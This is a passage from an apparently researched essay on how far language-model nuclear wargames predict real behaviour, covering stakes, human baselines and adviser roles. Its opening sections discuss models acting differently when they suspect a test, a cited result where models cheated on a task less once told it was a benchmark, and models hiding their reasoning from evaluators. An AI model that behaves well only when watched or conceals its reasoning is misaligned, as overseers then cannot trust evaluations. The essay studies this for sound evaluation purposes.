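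Chupilkin's sentence announced a test and stated its purpose, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Hsu and Arnesen's result suggests that stating the purpose had more influence. If so, leaving the word "test" out of a wargame's prompt isn't enough to remove that influence, because a model that reads about warheads and a list of 30 options can guess what the researchers want to know.

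The two studies found errors in opposite directions. Chupilkin's models looked more peaceful when they knew about the test. All six of Hsu and Arnesen's models did worse in tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for those that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A wargame could therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so researchers can't assume that real behaviour would be worse and adjust for it.

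A model's sensitivity to signs that it is being tested can also change between versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of attempts for Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 per cent for Fable 5.1. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it suggests that researchers can't assume a new version will ignore such cues just because the previous one did.

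Written explanations used to help reveal when a model suspected a test, because the model often said so. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of explanation, according to Axios, and much of the study's account of their strategy is based on them. AISI finds that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. Explanations from future wargames may therefore be less reliable evidence of why a model made its choices.

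Models may still have dispositions even if all this is true, just as people have driving habits even though they drive more carefully when they see a police car. A model's disposition may be a rule that connects situations to choices, and the added sentence shifted the choices of all 20 of Chupilkin's models in the same direction. But predicting what a model would do in a real crisis then requires knowing which test condition the crisis would resemble. Models' training text describes many more fictional nuclear crises than real ones. A model might respond to a real one as if it were another test, and no experiment has established what it would do in that case.

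### Students, elites and groups

Most participants in the human baselines were students, online workers or festival visitors. The exceptions are the national security experts in Lamparth and colleagues' study and the officers in Wolfe's game. If leaders choose differently from students, even a model that imitated students perfectly would make wrong predictions about states.

LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014), in *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, had 102 policy and business leaders with an average of 21 years' experience of international diplomacy or policy strategy play the ultimatum game. The leaders were more likely to reject low offers than students or the general public were, and the most experienced made the highest demands. These results conflict with the usual assumption in theories of international bargaining that such people care only about material gain, which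 would lead them to accept low offers.

A student baseline therefore understates how far these negotiators depart from classical theory, which many theorists would not have expected. A model that accepts any offer above zero, as the theory recommends, differs from students and even more from the negotiators. However, the experiment covers one game with modest sums, and refusing an unfair share of money is very different from refusing an ultimatum backed by military force.

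States also differ from individuals because they are run by groups and act on behalf of groups. *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups* (Van Lange and Bergmann, 2026) reviews decades of research and proposes that people can be both helpful and warlike because it is easier for two individuals than for two groups to reward each other's cooperation, feel empathy and come to feel safe with each other.

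In their account, conflict between groups builds in steps. People start with an intuitive mistrust of outsiders, so they favour their own group. The other group does the same, which gives each side evidence for its distrust. If one group's gain is the other's loss and people feel threatened, the relationship can turn into hostility and sometimes hatred.

If this is right, a cooperation rate of 37 per cent among pairs of students is probably too high for governments, and a model that matches it is too cooperative to represent one. However, group membership made no difference in the strike game with 176 students, but those students decided alone and their groups had no shared history. Van Lange and Bergmann expect the worst trouble between groups that have already treated each other badly.

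The simulated crises rarely show how a group makes decisions, because one model usually plays a whole government. Even the six officials in Lamparth and colleagues' simulations hardly argued. Some government decisions do rest with a single person. A US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's consent, but would usually hear from advisers first.

Researchers can't recruit hundreds of foreign ministers, but they could recruit a few dozen experienced officials and measure how far students' or models' choices differ from theirs. This calibration, which Hullman and colleagues describe, would work for games that officials are willing to play, under conditions close to those of the original measurement. It would not show how the same officials behave when a war is about to start.

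### Points and lives

People in experiments usually play for a few dollars, and models play for numbers in a prompt, while a crisis between states can put millions of lives at risk. The simplest way to test whether this difference matters is to vary the stakes and see whether players choose differently.

*Homo-Silicus* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2024) repeated a human experiment of this kind with three models that are now old. The original, published in 2016, had 162 Japanese students play 30 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Each player had 100, 200 or 400 yen and could keep it or send it to the other player, who received double. The students cooperated less as the sum grew, although even 400 yen was worth less than $4.

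The researchers presented each model with the three sums in one conversation and repeated this 400 times. They used no new human players. The table shows the percentage of times the models sent the money.

| Model | 100 yen | 200 yen | 400 yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 53 | 60 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 57 | 60 | 65 |

None of the models followed the human pattern. GPT-3.5 and Gemini cooperated slightly more as the sum grew, and GPT-4 hardly cooperated. The order of the questions had more effect than the sums. Each model cooperated most in the first game it saw and least in the third, whichever sum came first. Polachek and colleagues point out that the average rates of GPT-3.5 and Gemini were close to the students' rate at 100 yen, so a researcher who tested one sum in one order could have concluded that these models imitate people well.

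People don't always respond to stakes in the same way. Polachek and colleagues cite studies of two television shows in which contestants play a game much like the prisoner's dilemma for large prizes. The size of the prize had no important effect on the American show *Friend or Foe?*, but contestants on the British show *Golden Balls* cooperated less when more money was at stake.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models over a much wider range of stakes. Each model played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself, with penalties instead of rewards and no human players. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by the same factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. In theory, this should not affect how the models play, because it doesn't change which option is better.

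All five models changed their play anyway. The table gives each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales, in per cent.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | As the penalties grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37 | 45 | Fell, then recovered |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44 | 68 | Rose, then levelled off |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68 | 87 | Stayed high |
| Qwen3 235B | 40 | 49 | Fell slightly |
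| Grok 4.20 | 27 | 91 | Rose steeply |

Only GPT and Grok became more cooperative when more was at stake, and Grok accounts for much of the average effect. The largest changes also came among very small penalties, many of them fractions of a point. The models showed no common pattern between the original penalties and penalties a thousand times larger. The design can't rule out that they were reacting to decimal points more than to the stakes.

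Another result casts doubt on how well the models understood the game. Each prompt told the model that it was either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. Han, Huynh and colleagues could not establish why.

Kundu and colleagues multiplied the payoffs in their one-shot prisoner's dilemma by 3 and by 10 and found no notable change in the models' choices. This may be compatible with the other study, in which most of the change came when payoffs were multiplied by less than one. The two studies also used different models and prompts.

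All these experiments multiply gains and losses by the same number. In a nuclear crisis, the possible losses grow far more than the possible gains. Take the usual prisoner's dilemma, but let mutual defection cost each player 1,000 points instead of earning 1. If *q* is the chance that the other player defects:

- cooperating earns 3(1 − *q*) on average
- defecting earns 5(1 − *q*) − 1,000*q*

Cooperating is now better whenever *q* is above 0.2 per cent, and the game has become a form of chicken. Multiplying every payoff in the original game by a million would not produce this change. A game can therefore represent lives only if its payoffs are in the right proportions, however large they are.

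The objection that points aren't real matters to different degrees for the two conclusions. It is serious for the one about states, because leaders in a crisis fear for actual people, including themselves. Van Lange and Bergmann offer some reassurance that people with a strong concern for others cooperate more whether the money is real or imaginary, but that research doesn't cover situations where lives are at risk.

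For models, the gap is smaller. A model that advises a government in a real war also receives only text and has no more at stake than it had in the game. The important question is whether it responds sensibly to descriptions of deaths. The models Chupilkin tested gave civilian deaths considerable weight even when the prompt left out the sentence about testing. But the prompt described those deaths only as "low" or "high", so the experiment can't show whether a model would treat a million deaths differently from a thousand.

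### Leaders and advisers

Payne's models led states and gave the orders, but the public evidence of military use doesn't show a model in charge of a government. Axios reports that the US military used Claude during the January 2026 raid on the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, which led to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but it doesn't describe what Claude did. It also reports that xAI has agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues write in *Shall We Play a Game?* (a different work from Payne's of the same name) that military organisations have begun using models in wargames to study the consequences of real decisions.

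An adviser doesn't make the decision but can influence it by leaving out an option, overstating the risk of another, or making a threat seem routine. The person who receives the advice can also reject it. A wargame in which a model's choice takes effect at once doesn't measure how the model's advice would influence people or whether they would reject it.

GPT-5.2 was much more restrained as an adviser in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark than as a leader in Payne's simulated crises, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show how much the role mattered.

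Models' advice also depends on which state they are advising. Averaged over the eight models in the benchmark, the share of nuclear options was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may come from the models' knowledge of each state's policies. In a sample of answers for China, a quarter mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Payne's study and the one by Rivera and colleagues used invented states, so they leave out the identity of real states, which evidently affects models' recommendations.

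Jensen and colleagues worry less about nuclear use than about nuclear threats, which the models recommended much more often. They argue that decision-support tools that suggest such threats so readily could help make them seem normal. They also caution that a deployed system may behave differently from the models they tested, because it has its own instructions, documents and tools.

Payne's best defence is that a model could reason the same way when it advises a state as when it leads one. For example, a model that treats every concession as a defeat when it makes the decisions may describe concessions that way in its advice. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by giving the same model the same crisis twice, once with the power to decide and once with a leader to advise. They would then need to give the advice to experienced officials and compare their decisions with those of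 officials who received none.

The distinction between advising and deciding may also weaken. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) warns about AI agents that read sensitive data and act on their own, because a failure inside a military workflow can spread quickly. Such an agent wouldn't choose whether to go to war, but it might make many smaller choices that no official reviews in time.

### Uses that need less transfer

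Researchers can learn from these games without assuming that a game predicts a war, most safely by comparing conditions within one game. If two sets of runs differ only in the deadline, a difference in the results is evidence about the deadline's effect on that model, even if the rest of the game is unrealistic. Elbaum and Panter found through such a comparison that asking a model to reflect on de-escalation reduced escalation. These comparisons are weaker evidence about people, who may respond in the opposite direction, as they did on one of Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' networks.

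A model can also suggest hypotheses for researchers to test on people. Running a crisis a few hundred times with a model costs far less than bringing in a few hundred officers, so a designer could try many versions and then test the most interesting ones on human players. The model doesn't need to resemble a person for this purpose, because the human experiment provides the evidence. However, the model may mostly repeat ideas from the strategic literature in its training data, and so steer researchers towards hypotheses that strategists already believe.

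A stress test is meant to show whether a model can be made to fail, so even one bad result is informative. If a model orders a nuclear strike because a deadline is close, its developer knows that this can happen and can look for the cause, even if nobody knows how often it would happen in practice. A good result is weaker evidence, because the model may have recognised the test or may answer the next prompt differently.

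Panda and Reddie prefer uses of language models in which people remain the players. Models could write scenarios, prepare answers to questions that players are likely to ask, and check a scenario for contradictions before the game. During play, they could suggest how an adversary might respond. Afterwards, they could search hundreds of pages of notes for moments when a player's stated reasons didn't fit the decision. But a model that writes the scenario can still influence what the players think is possible.

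Matlin's demand in *Position* for an auditable safety case is stricter. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and railways already have to make them. Matlin makes this demand while thinking highly of the models' abilities. *Shall We Play a Game?*, by Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, argues that the models are rapidly approaching expert ability in strategic planning and will one day exceed it, which gives their mistakes more influence.

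Researchers who want to apply results from a simulated crisis to coercion between states would have to identify the exact model and prompt, report how much the results change between runs and rewordings, and explain why the game's payoffs and options fit the conflict in question. If their conclusion is about a foreign government, they would also need evidence that the model responds to threats as that government's officials do. None of the crisis simulations so far comes close to meeting these requirements, and most were not designed to.

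*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) proposes similar limits for simulations of whole societies. It calls for reports on how developers built and used a simulation, and for somebody to be accountable for the consequences. It also argues that nobody should simulate a population without that population's participation. The accountability requirement can easily be applied to wargames, but a rival government is unlikely to participate because doing so would help an adversary predict its behaviour. Without its participation, errors in the simulation are harder to find.

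Matlin's condition applies only to games that inform policy, and a full safety case would be excessive for a researcher who wants ideas for a human experiment. In practice, it is hard to keep exploratory games from informing policy, because officials can read about them in newspapers, which repeated Payne's 95 per cent figure long before anyone ran the same crises with people. Labelling a result "exploratory" will not keep a striking number out of briefings, so researchers who publish one should also state how many games they ran, what the rules rewarded and whether any people played.

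Governments may deploy AI without waiting for safety cases. According to FAS, the US Defense Department calls in its strategy documents for a "wartime" approach to removing obstacles to testing and deployment. An audit before each use would be one of those obstacles.
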